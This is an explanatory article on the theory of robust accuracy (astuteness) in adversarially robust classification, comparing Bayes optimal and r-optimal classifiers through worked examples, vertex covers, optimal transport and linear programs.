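# Robust accuracy objectives in adversarially robust classification and their relation to Bayes optimal classifiers

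## What does it mean to be accurate where a classifier is robust?

Adversarially robust classification is the study of machine learning classifiers whose predictions stay the same under small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign" to a photograph. Classifiers trained on labelled examples are often highly accurate on new examples of the same kind, but they can still fail when an adversary slightly alters an input to change the prediction. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes a stop sign that someone defaces slightly so that an autonomous vehicle mistakes it for a yield sign.

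Ordinary accuracy does not measure this weakness, because it counts only predictions on unaltered inputs. Researchers therefore use a second score, called astuteness or robust accuracy, which is the fraction of examples on which the classifier is right and keeps the same prediction under every permitted alteration. Much of the theory concerns the classifier that maximizes astuteness and how it differs from the Bayes optimal classifier, which maximizes ordinary accuracy. How the two differ depends heavily on the exact definitions used.

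### Data, accuracy and the Bayes optimal classifier

Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, which is either plus or minus. Examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution D. D has two parts: μ, which gives the probability that an input falls in any given region, and η(x), the probability that input x has the label plus. Labels may be random even when the input is known. For example, two patients with identical measurements can differ in whether they are ill. If η(x) is always 0 or 1, the labels are deterministic.

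The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that it labels a random example correctly, P[f(x) = y]. At an input x, predicting plus is correct with probability η(x), and predicting minus is correct with probability 1 − η(x). The Bayes optimal classifier maximises accuracy by predicting plus wherever η(x) is at least 1/2 and minus elsewhere. Where η(x) = 0.7, it predicts plus and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest possible error rate there.

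The rule determines the prediction only on the support of the distribution, meaning the set of inputs where the distribution places probability, together with their limit points. Outside the support, η is undefined, and predictions cannot affect accuracy because no examples occur there. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, describe an extreme case in which all the data lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space. Accuracy then determines the Bayes optimal classifier only on that surface. So there are usually many Bayes optimal classifiers, which agree on the data and may disagree everywhere else.

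That freedom is harmless if accuracy is the only concern, but it matters a great deal when an adversary can alter inputs, because altered inputs tend to fall outside the support. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of a photograph of a panda with faint noise added. The noisy picture is no longer a photograph, so it lies outside the support of a distribution of photographs, though any person would still call it a panda.

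### Three points on a line

A very small distribution is enough to make most of these ideas concrete. Let inputs be positions on a line, and let only three of them ever occur:

| Point | Position | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | minus | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | plus | 0.3 |
| C | 9 | plus | 0.5 |

A and B are close together and have opposite labels, while C is far from any point with the opposite label. This arrangement is a one-dimensional version of a picture in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021). The labels are deterministic, so any classifier that predicts minus at 0 and plus at 1 and 9 has accuracy 1 and is Bayes optimal. Its predictions elsewhere, such as at 0.3, 5 or −20, don't affect its accuracy.

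### Balls, adversarial examples and the robustness radius

A metric, which assigns a distance to every pair of inputs, measures how far an adversary moves an input. Two common choices are Euclidean distance and, for images, the largest change to any single coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel. The adversary may move an input x to any point in the ball B(x, r), the set of all inputs at distance at most r from x. Many papers write the perturbation radius r as epsilon.

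Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example using a ground-truth classifier, which models how a person would label any input and has a third label for meaningless noise. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example to x if it lies within the permitted distance r of x, the ground truth gives both the same meaningful label, and the trained classifier is right at x but wrong at x′. Most of the theory of robust accuracy omits the ground truth and assumes that every input within r of x should have the same label as x. This assumption is reasonable when r is small compared with the distance between the classes. When r is larger, a classifier that correctly changes its prediction within that distance counts as fragile.

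A classifier is locally robust at x when it gives the same prediction everywhere in B(x, r), even if that prediction is wrong. Wang and colleagues measure local robustness by the robustness radius, the shortest distance from x to an input that receives a different prediction (strictly, the infimum of such distances). For example, the classifier on the line that predicts minus below 0.5 and plus from 0.5 upwards has a robustness radius of 0.5 at A and B, and 8.5 at C.

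Papers differ on whether the ball includes its edge. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, use a closed ball, which includes it, while Chowdhury and Urner use an open one. The choice matters only at exact ties. At r = 0.5, the closed balls around A and B share the single point 0.5, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both. With open balls, the classifier that switches at 0.5 is correct and robust at both. The discussion below uses the closed ball.

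Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same label, can have a robustness radius of at least r at every input. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, its prediction changes somewhere on the line segment between them, and inputs next to the change have a robustness radius close to zero. They therefore count robustness only at inputs drawn from the data distribution. Inputs near the decision boundary, where predictions change, then don't count against the classifier if no data fall there.

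### Astuteness

Robustness alone is a poor goal, since constant classifiers have all of it. Wang and colleagues combined it with correctness and named the result astuteness. In the form that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give it, the astuteness of f at radius r is

P[ f(x′) = y for all x′ in B(x, r) ],

where the probability is over a random example (x, y). The ball contains x itself, so the condition includes f(x) = y, and every other input in the ball must receive that same correct label. At r = 0 the ball shrinks to the single input x and astuteness is simply accuracy. As r grows the condition becomes harder to meet, so astuteness can only fall or stay level.

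If the adversary on the line has a budget of r = 0.4, the balls around A, B and C run from −0.4 to 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.4 and from 8.6 to 9.4, and do not overlap. A Bayes optimal classifier can then assign any labels to nearly all of each ball, so it can be robust at any selection of the three points and fragile at the rest. Its astuteness is the total probability of the points where it is robust, which can be 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 1, even though its accuracy is perfect in every case.

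The low scores come from classifiers with tiny islands of one label inside a region of the other. The islands here are single points, but very short intervals would also work. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes adversarial fragility in terms of such islands, which hold so little probability that random inputs almost never land on them, although an adversary can nudge an input into one.

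A Bayes optimal classifier can also be fragile without islands. In an example from Petersen and Zech, the data lie on a straight segment in a higher-dimensional space, and the label changes at the midpoint. A flat boundary perpendicular to the segment at its midpoint classifies every data point correctly and is far from most of them. Tilting the boundary about the midpoint until it runs almost along the segment leaves every data point on its correct side, so the tilted classifier is also Bayes optimal. But a data point that was at distance 1 from the boundary may now be at distance 0.01. One remedy is to extend the Bayes rule outside the support by giving each point there the label of the nearest support point.

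### Joint or conditional?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) formally define astuteness as a joint probability, the fraction of all examples on which a classifier c is both correct and robust. But they introduce it as "accuracy on those examples where c is also r-robust", which reads naturally as a conditional probability, the accuracy computed over only the examples where c is robust, and the two can differ enormously.

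Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 examples. The first is robust on only 10 of them and correct on all 10, so its accuracy given robustness is 100% and its astuteness is 1%. The second is robust on 900 and correct on 855 of those, so its accuracy given robustness is 95% and its astuteness is 85.5%. Maximising accuracy given robustness would mean choosing the first classifier, even though it is either already wrong or can be fooled by an adversary on the other 990 examples. In most problems, a classifier can trivially maximise accuracy given robustness by being robust only on a few inputs with near-certain labels, because inputs where it is not robust are not counted.

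A second conditional score in use is the share of correctly classified examples on which the classifier is robust. The table compares all of these scores for seven classifiers on the three-point line at r = 0.4.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust | Astuteness | Correct, given robust | Robust, given correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus below 0.5, plus from there up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minus below 0.2, plus from there up | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
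| Plus only at 1 and 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Plus only at 0.1, 1 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Plus everywhere | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Minus everywhere | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Minus only at 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier with plus only at 1 and 9 scores 1 for correctness given robustness, because A is the only point where it is robust and it gets A right. Its astuteness is 0.2. The constant classifier that predicts minus everywhere is robust at every input and right one time in five. The classifier in the bottom row gets A wrong and is not robust there, so neither conditional score counts A. Both scores are therefore 1, although the classifier mislabels a fifth of the data, and reporting them together would not reveal the problem.

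A classifier's accuracy and robustness bound its astuteness, which is at most the smaller of the two and at least their sum minus 1. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy that is robust on 60% of inputs has an astuteness between 55% and 60%.

Joint and conditional scores also differ in published measurements. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) concerns models that predict an angle, and counts a prediction as correct when it falls within 10 degrees of the truth. For a perturbation radius of 0.15 pixels, the proposed method was provably robust and correct on 95% of the test set, compared with 39% and 2% for two competing methods. On the inputs where each method could prove robustness, all three were correct nearly 100% of the time, so the conditional score does not reflect the large differences in their joint scores.

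Accuracy given robustness fails as a training objective, but it is useful as a measure of trust in individual predictions. Whether a classifier is robust at x does not depend on the true label, so a user can sometimes establish that it is robust at a new input whose label is unknown. Accuracy given robustness is then the probability that the prediction is right.

### Splitting the robust risk

Robust risk, also called adversarial risk, is one minus astuteness: the probability that the adversary ends up with a wrong prediction. A classifier can fail on an example in two ways that exclude each other. It may be wrong at x already, in which case the adversary need do nothing, or it may be right at x but change its prediction somewhere in the ball. Adding the probabilities gives

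robust risk = P[f(x) ≠ y] + P[f(x) = y, and f is not locally robust at x].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two terms natural error and boundary error, and note that they can be weighted unequally to favour accuracy or robustness. They stated the identity for two labels, but it holds unchanged for any number of labels, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses this general form.

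The same paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example where the two terms conflict. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is cut into stripes of width r with labels that alternate between plus and minus. The Bayes optimal classifier follows the stripes. It has natural error 0, but every input lies within r of a stripe's edge, so its boundary error and robust risk are both 1. A classifier that predicts plus everywhere has natural error 1/2 and boundary error 0, so its robust risk is 1/2, the lowest that any classifier can reach in this example.

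Random labels can produce the same reversal. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) let η oscillate around 1/2 so quickly that every ball of radius r contains both inputs where plus is more likely and inputs where minus is. The Bayes optimal classifier then has astuteness 0, while a constant classifier has astuteness 1/2. For this reason, the literature distinguishes the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest astuteness at radius r, from the Bayes optimal one.

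The second term of the split covers only examples that the classifier gets right. Without that restriction it becomes the margin mass, the probability that an input lies within r of the decision boundary whatever its label. Lange and colleagues, who call this quantity boundary volume, therefore state that robust risk is at most classification error plus boundary volume. The sum exceeds the robust risk by exactly the probability that an example is both misclassified and within r of the boundary, since it counts those examples twice. For the classifier on the line that predicts minus only at 0.1, the error, margin mass and robust risk are all 0.2, so the sum is twice the robust risk. Margin mass has the advantage of not involving labels, so one can study it as a property of the classifier and the inputs alone.

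### How astuteness is measured

Accuracy is easy to estimate by counting the classifier's correct predictions on a test set. Astuteness is harder to estimate because a correct prediction at x doesn't guarantee correct predictions at the infinitely many other inputs in the ball. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all networks. In practice, researchers find one estimate below the true value and one above it.

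The upper estimate comes from attacks. An attack starts from a correctly classified input and searches the ball for a point where the prediction changes. If it finds one, the classifier is certainly not robust there. If it finds none, the input may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. Counting every unbroken input as robust therefore gives a figure at least as high as the true astuteness on the test set. A stronger attack breaks more inputs and brings the figure closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, but it usually takes more computation. On the three-point line, take the classifier with plus only at 0.1, 1 and 9, whose astuteness is 0. An attack that tests only the two ends of each ball succeeds at B and C, but at A it tests −0.4 and 0.4 and misses the plus at 0.1, so the estimate is 0.2.

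The lower estimate comes from certificates, which are proofs that the prediction cannot change within distance r of a given input. A simple kind applies when the classifier takes the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score, meaning that moving the input by some distance changes the score by no more than that distance. If the score at x is 0.5, it cannot reach zero within distance 0.4, so the prediction at x is certified for r = 0.4. The certified accuracy is the fraction of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

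A classifier may be robust at a point even when the method cannot certify it there. Suppose the classifier that switches at 0.5 uses the score x − 0.5. The scores at A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, so all three points receive certificates at r = 0.4, and certified accuracy equals the true astuteness of 1. Halving the score everywhere leaves every prediction unchanged, so the classifier is as robust as before. But the scores at A and B shrink to −0.25 and 0.25, so a certificate that assumes just the 1-Lipschitz property now covers only C, and certified accuracy drops to 0.5.

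*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how a verifier typically replaces the set of outputs reachable from a ball around an input with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set crosses the decision boundary, the verifier rejects the input, even when the reachable outputs do not cross it. A sound verifier errs only by rejecting robust inputs, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

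Some papers report both attack-based and certified accuracy for the same model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) evaluated its certified classifiers with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, and found that attack-based accuracy was higher than certified accuracy at every budget tested. The paper presents this as a sign that the certificates are correct, but the evidence is weak because an unsound certificate could pass the same test if the attacks missed the adversarial examples it wrongly ruled out. If attack-based accuracy had been lower, the attacks would have succeeded on at least one certified input, which would show conclusively that the proof or its implementation was wrong.

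The bracket is valid only when both ends measure the same quantity, which fails if one end is a conditional score. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks with certificates obtained by classifying many noisy copies of an input and bounding the share of votes for the winning label. The attack-based figure exceeded the certified one by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to a conservative statistical bound computed from 200 noisy copies. But the paper also warns that the attack-based figure covers only inputs that the classifier originally got right, while the certified figure covers all inputs. If a classifier is 80% accurate and no attack succeeds, the attack-based figure is 100% while the astuteness is at most 80%, a gap of 20 points that has nothing to do with the certificate.

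Two further differences affect that comparison. The attacks were built against a substitute model and then transferred, which probably makes them weaker and the attack figure too high. They also had a budget in the largest-coordinate metric, whereas the certificates used the same number as a Euclidean radius. The largest-coordinate ball contains the Euclidean one, so the attacks had more room than the certificates covered, which would lower the attack figure. Multiplying the attack figure by the ordinary accuracy removes the mismatch in denominators but not these two differences, so it is impossible to tell without new measurements how much of the 30 points comes from the certificate.

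## Which classifier is best at a fixed perturbation radius?

The Bayes optimal classifier predicts the more probable label at each input separately. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) point out in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that no such input-by-input rule maximises astuteness. Success on an example at x depends on the predictions throughout the ball around x, whose points also lie in the balls around other inputs. On the three-point line at r = 0.8, predicting plus at 0.5 is necessary for success on the plus example at 1 but causes failure on the minus example at 0.

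In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) construct what they call the r-optimal classifier by first choosing the inputs at which it will be robust, then assigning its predictions.

### From predictions to robust regions

Take any classifier f and let S₊ be the set of inputs where f predicts plus throughout the ball of radius r. Let S₋ be the corresponding set for minus. Every other input has both labels somewhere in its ball, so f is not robust there. An example therefore counts towards astuteness exactly when its input lies in the region that matches its label. Since an input x has the label plus with probability η(x),

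astuteness of f at r = ∫ over S₊ of η(x) dμ(x) + ∫ over S₋ of (1 − η(x)) dμ(x).

With more than two labels, there is one region and one integral for each label.

In the formula, any small patch of inputs can belong to S₊, S₋, or neither. A patch with probability 0.1 and η = 0.7 contributes 0.07 to astuteness if it is in S₊, 0.03 if it is in S₋, and nothing otherwise. If the regions could take any shape, assigning every patch to its more probable label would maximize astuteness, and this assignment is the Bayes rule.

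But the regions S₊ and S₋ can't have arbitrary shapes, because every input in S₊ must be more than 2r away from every input in S₋. If an input in S₊ and an input in S₋ were at most 2r apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, so f would have to predict both plus and minus there, which is impossible.

Conversely, for any two sets S₊ and S₋ separated in this way, there is a classifier that predicts plus at every input within r of S₊ and minus at every input within r of S₋. These two zones cannot overlap, because a shared point would put some member of S₊ within 2r of some member of S₋. Elsewhere the classifier can predict either label. It robustly predicts the intended label at every input in the two sets, so its astuteness is at least the value that the formula gives for those sets.

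Finding the best classifier is therefore equivalent to finding the sets S₊ and S₋ that maximise the sum of the two integrals while being more than 2r apart. The r-optimal classifier takes such a pair and extends each set's label to all points within distance r of that set. At r = 0 the sets only have to be disjoint, and the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes optimal one.

The finished classifier's robust regions can be larger than the chosen sets, because the free predictions may enlarge them. Yang and colleagues state that the regions are exactly the chosen sets, but their conclusion still holds because the chosen sets already reach the maximum astuteness.

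### Finitely many points

When only finitely many inputs occur, the problem can be represented as a graph. Each combination of input and label that occurs is a vertex, weighted by its probability. An edge joins two vertices when their labels differ and the balls of radius r around their inputs intersect, which in Euclidean space means that the inputs are at most 2r apart. No deterministic classifier can be correct and robust at both ends of an edge.

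A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The examples on which a classifier fails must form a vertex cover, because no classifier can succeed at both ends of an edge. Conversely, no two vertices outside a cover conflict, so the construction above gives a classifier that succeeds on all of them. The lowest possible robust risk is therefore the smallest total probability of any vertex cover.

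On the three-point line, A (minus, probability 0.2) is at 0, B (plus, 0.3) is at 1 and C (plus, 0.5) is at 9. At r = 0.4 the balls are disjoint, so the graph has no edges and the highest astuteness is 1. At r = 2 an edge joins A and B, which are 1 apart, but not A and C, which are 9 apart. The best classifier gives up A because A is less probable than B. It predicts plus everywhere within 2 of B, from −1 to 3. This interval includes A, so the classifier mislabels A even without an adversary, and its astuteness and accuracy are both 0.8.

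| Radius r | Conflicts | Highest astuteness | Accuracy of the r-optimal classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none | 1 | 1 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | A–B | 0.8 | 0.8 or 1 |
| From 1 to just below 4.5 | A–B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 and above | A–B and A–C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Between r = 0.5 and r = 1, an r-optimal classifier has to give up robustness at A but can still label A correctly. At r = 0.7, robustness at B requires predicting plus only from 0.3 to 1.7, so the classifier can predict minus at 0 and keep perfect accuracy. From r = 1 onwards, B's ball contains A, so an r-optimal classifier must mislabel A. No Bayes optimal classifier is then r-optimal. A Bayes optimal classifier labels both A and B correctly, which puts a wrong label inside each of their balls, so it can be robust only at C and its astuteness is at most 0.5.

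The same graph also works when labels are random. An input that can have either label appears as two vertices, and an edge always joins them because their balls coincide. At r = 0 these are the only edges, and the minimum-weight cover consists of the less probable label at each input, which again gives the Bayes rule.

Comparing each point with its neighbours is not enough to find the cover with the least total probability. Suppose points labelled plus, minus and plus lie at 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and let r = 0.6. The middle point conflicts with both of the others and is more probable than either. Keeping it means dropping both neighbours, which gives an astuteness of 0.4, while dropping it gives 0.6.

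With two classes, every edge joins a plus vertex to a minus vertex, and in such graphs a smallest cover can be found efficiently. Yang and colleagues weight training examples equally, so they can derive a smallest cover from a largest matching, which is a largest set of edges that share no vertices. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds such a matching among n examples with m conflicts in time of order m√n. Unequal probabilities require a maximum-flow computation, which is also efficient. Yang and colleagues delete the examples in the cover before training, a method they call adversarial pruning.

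### The adversary's best strategy is a matching

The matching also describes how the adversary should attack. At r = 2 on the three-point line, the adversary can move every A example and two thirds of the B examples to 0.5. The input 0.5 then occurs with each label with probability 0.2, so a classifier is wrong there with probability 0.2 whichever label it predicts. No classifier can therefore have a robust risk below 0.2, and the classifier that gives up A has exactly that risk.

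In general, the adversary pairs portions of plus probability with equal portions of minus probability, using only pairs whose balls meet, and moves both members of each pair to a common point. The two labels are equally likely there, so the classifier can do no better than guess. It misclassifies half of the paired probability, so the best attack pairs as much as possible. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most the adversary can pair off from each class equals the smallest weight of a vertex cover. The adversary's best attack and the classifier's best defence therefore give the same robust risk.

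Optimal transport extends the argument to continuous distributions. It is the mathematics of pairing the mass of one distribution with that of another as cheaply as possible, given a cost for each pair of points. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, set the cost at 0 for two inputs at most 2r apart and at 1 for two inputs farther apart. Let the classes be equally likely, let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of their inputs, and let D_r be the lowest average cost of any pairing. D_r is then the fraction of each class that has no usable partner in the best pairing. Pydi and Jog prove that

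lowest robust risk = ½ (1 − D_r), and so highest astuteness = ½ (1 + D_r).

At r = 0, D_r is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary error of the Bayes optimal classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had already obtained a similar result for classifiers with any measurable plus region. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof and showed that the equality also holds when the plus region must be closed.

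Their proof contains the r-optimal classifier. For any closed set G of inputs, the plus examples in G can pair only with minus examples within 2r of G, so at least p₊(G) − p₋(inputs within 2r of G) of the plus class remains unpaired. By Strassen's theorem, the largest value of this difference over all closed sets G is D_r. A classifier that predicts plus within r of G and minus everywhere else succeeds on every plus example in G and on every minus example more than 2r from G. Its astuteness is therefore at least (1 + the same difference)/2, so a G that gives the largest difference also gives an optimal classifier. The distance is 2r because the plus label extends r beyond G and the adversary can move a minus example by a further r.

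For example, suppose plus examples always occur at 0, minus examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and r = 0.2. Only the minus examples from 0 to 0.4 can pair with a plus example, so D_r = 0.6 and the highest astuteness is 0.8. The classifier that predicts plus up to 0.2 and minus beyond it achieves this, because it is correct under every allowed perturbation for all plus examples and for the 60% of minus examples beyond 0.4. Its accuracy is 0.9. The Bayes optimal classifier that predicts plus only at 0 has accuracy 1 but astuteness 0.4.

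For r ≥ 0.5, every minus example has a partner, so no classifier has a robust risk below 1/2. Pydi and Jog report a lowest robust risk of 3/8 for the same two classes at r = 0.75, but this must be a mistake, since their own theorem gives 1/2.

The formula with ½ applies only to equally likely classes. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) states a result for classes of any size. Suppose the adversary moves the inputs of each class by at most r, producing a new data distribution. The lowest robust risk on the original data equals the highest Bayes error the adversary can produce this way. An adversary who must choose an attack before seeing the classifier can therefore cause as much error as one who sees the classifier first. On the three-point line at r = 2, moving all of A and B to 0.5 gives a Bayes error of 0.2, which agrees with the vertex cover.

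### Several classes and randomised predictions

A randomised classifier, unlike the deterministic ones considered so far, assigns a probability to each label at each input and draws its prediction from those probabilities. The adversary knows the probabilities but must choose the altered input before the draw. The classifier's robust success on an example with label y is the lowest probability it gives to y anywhere in the ball, and its robust accuracy is the average robust success over the data.

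With two classes, randomising the classifier never raises the best achievable robust accuracy. Suppose a randomised classifier predicts plus at x with probability h(x). For a threshold t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, consider the deterministic classifier that predicts plus wherever h(x) exceeds t. It succeeds on a plus example if t is below the lowest value of h in the ball around that example. The probability of this equals that lowest value, which is also the randomised classifier's probability of predicting correctly under the worst perturbation. The same argument applies to minus examples. Averaged over t, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same robust accuracy as the randomised one, so at least one of them does at least as well.

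With three or more classes this argument fails, since a single threshold no longer divides the labels. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, solve the problem for any finite set of examples with a linear program. This is an optimisation in which both the objective and the constraints are linear, so standard software can handle it. Write p_v for the probability of example v and q_v for the robust success on it. The program is

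maximise the sum of p_v q_v over all examples, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and, for every group of examples from different classes whose balls share a point, the sum of q_v over the group being at most 1.

Each constraint is necessary, because at the shared point the probabilities of the different labels cannot add up to more than 1. Together the constraints are also sufficient. Given values that satisfy them, a classifier can assign each class, at any input, the largest q_v among the examples of that class whose balls contain the input. These largest values come from examples of different classes whose balls all contain the input, so they add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to any label. Dai and colleagues call the collection of such groups of examples the conflict hypergraph, since a group may have more than two members. A single example counts as a group of one.

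Two arrangements of three examples u, v and w, each from a different class, show when randomising helps. In a triangle of conflicts, each pair of the balls of radius r around the examples meets, but no point lies in all three. In a common overlap, all three balls share a point. If the examples are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the balls form a triangle of conflicts when r is at least 0.5 and below about 0.577, and a common overlap from about 0.577 upwards.

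| | Triangle of conflicts | Common overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy | max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) | max(p_u, p_v, p_w) |
| Equal probabilities, deterministic | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal probabilities, randomised | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In either arrangement, a deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one of the three examples. In the triangle of conflicts, a randomised classifier can choose between the labels of u and v with equal probability where their balls meet, and do the same for the other pairs. Every example then receives its correct label with probability at least 1/2 wherever the adversary moves it. This fails if all three balls share a point, because three labels would each need probability 1/2 there. Randomising improves on the best constant prediction only if all three examples have probability below 1/2. If one example has probability above 1/2, always predicting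 its label is optimal.

Dai and colleagues describe the expressions in the table's first row as the optimal loss, which is the lowest robust risk. Their own linear program shows that the expressions are the robust accuracy, so the loss is one minus each of them. For the triangle, the constraints are that q_u + q_v, q_u + q_w and q_v + q_w are each at most 1. The best solution sets either one value to 1 and the others to 0, or all three to 1/2, which gives a robust accuracy of max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2). If u has almost all the probability, for example, this maximum is close to 1, and the loss must be close to 0 because always predicting u's label is almost always right.

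Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value that minimizes where the first maximizes. Here the dual assigns a weight to each group and minimizes the total weight, subject to the condition that the groups containing an example have a combined weight of at least that example's probability. Each solution describes an attack in which the adversary moves the members of a group to a point that their balls share. For three equally likely examples in a triangle of conflicts, each pair has weight 1/6, for a total of 1/2. The adversary moves each example to either of its two overlaps with equal probability, and any classifier is right on the perturbed examples at most half the time.

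The dual also identifies examples on which every optimal classifier has zero robust success. An example is in this category if some dual solution with the lowest total weight gives it more weight than its probability. On the three-point line at r = 2, the group of A and B needs a weight of 0.3 to cover B's probability. This is more than A's probability of 0.2, so every optimal classifier has zero robust success on A. C needs a weight of 0.5 on its own, which brings the total to 0.8, the highest astuteness found earlier.

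The gain from randomising depends on the adversary not seeing the draw. An adversary who knew the outcome at every input in advance would in effect face a deterministic classifier, and could hold its astuteness to 1/3 in the triangle. The triangle cannot occur when distance is the largest change to any coordinate, because the balls are then boxes, and boxes that all meet in pairs share a point. Randomising can still help under this metric if the conflicts form a longer ring. With five equally likely examples from three classes, each in conflict only with its two neighbours in the ring, a deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on at most two of them, for an astuteness of 0.4, while a randomised one can achieve 0.5.

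Allowing randomised predictions can also make the optimum easier to compute. Yang and colleagues note that, for three or more labels, finding the smallest set of examples to delete is NP-hard, although a greedy method provably comes within a factor of two. The linear program avoids this deletion problem, but the number of groups can grow as fast as the product of the class sizes. Dai and colleagues therefore solve a reduced program that includes only groups of up to a chosen size m. Because it has fewer constraints, it never underestimates the best robust accuracy. They show that it gives the exact answer to an easier game, in which the adversary must also give the classifier a list of m labels that includes the true one. For three equally likely examples with a common overlap, the reduced program with m = 2 gives 1/2 instead of the true 1/3.

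García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, extend the transport formulation to general distributions with K classes. The adversary moves each class within the permitted distance and tries to make the classes overlap. At each location the best classifier predicts the class with the most mass there, so its robust accuracy is the total mass of the smallest distribution that covers all the moved classes. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a transport problem that matches K classes instead of two. The adversary can also plan an optimal attack by considering groups of at most K points at a time.

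### Existence, and whether the ball includes its edge

With finitely many examples and two classes, a best classifier always exists because there are only finitely many covers to compare. For continuous distributions, existence isn't obvious because astuteness might approach its supremum along a sequence of classifiers without any classifier reaching it.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists for two classes when the allowed perturbations form a closed ball in any norm, as long as the inputs of at least one class have a density. This corrects the version of their theorem published in 2021, which covered fewer norms and lacked the density condition. Frank states an existence result without that condition and credits it to other work.

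The proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose robust risks approach the lowest possible value. For each classifier, it considers the set of inputs from which the adversary can reach the plus region. These sets converge along some subsequence, except on a set of zero volume. A class with a density assigns no probability to that set, so the limiting classifier has the lowest robust risk.

Awasthi and colleagues also show that, for one of the best classifiers, every input labelled plus lies in some ball of radius r that is labelled plus throughout. Suppose that a classifier labels some inputs plus that lie in no such ball, and relabel them minus. If the classifier was robustly correct on a plus example, it labelled the whole ball around that example plus, so the ball contains none of the relabelled inputs. The change therefore does not reduce robust accuracy on plus examples, and it can only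 help on minus examples. The same argument, with the labels swapped, applies to minus inputs that lie in no all-minus ball.

The theorem is for closed balls, and Awasthi and colleagues expect a similar one for open balls. When both classes have densities, the choice doesn't affect any classifier's astuteness, because the two conventions differ only for inputs at distance exactly r from a region, and these inputs have zero volume.

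The choice between open and closed balls does matter when individual points have positive probability, as in the tie between A and B at r = 0.5. Exact ties are common in digital images because brightness takes a limited number of levels. If the largest pixel difference between two images of different classes is 16 levels, they conflict at a radius of 8 levels only if the balls are closed.

Yang and colleagues mix the two conventions. They count an input as robust when the nearest differently labelled input is at distance r or more, which corresponds to an open ball, and they allow the robust regions to lie exactly 2r apart. But they extend each label to distance r inclusive, so a midpoint between two such regions would receive both labels. The definition can be fixed for open balls by extending labels only to distances below r, and for closed balls by requiring a separation of more than 2r,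 as in the derivation above. Their pruning method has the same mismatch. Its definition allows two oppositely labelled examples exactly 2r apart to remain, but its graph joins them with an edge, so one must be removed.

### When is the r-optimal classifier unique?

In ordinary classification, two Bayes optimal classifiers count as the same if they differ only on inputs with zero probability. This test doesn't work for r-optimal classifiers, because relabelling inputs that never occur can change astuteness. Frank instead calls two r-optimal classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every way of labelling the inputs on which they disagree gives another r-optimal classifier. The r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy when all r-optimal classifiers are equivalent in this way. For data with a density and r above 0, this happens exactly when all of them lose the same probability of plus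 examples to the adversary, and hence also the same probability of minus examples.

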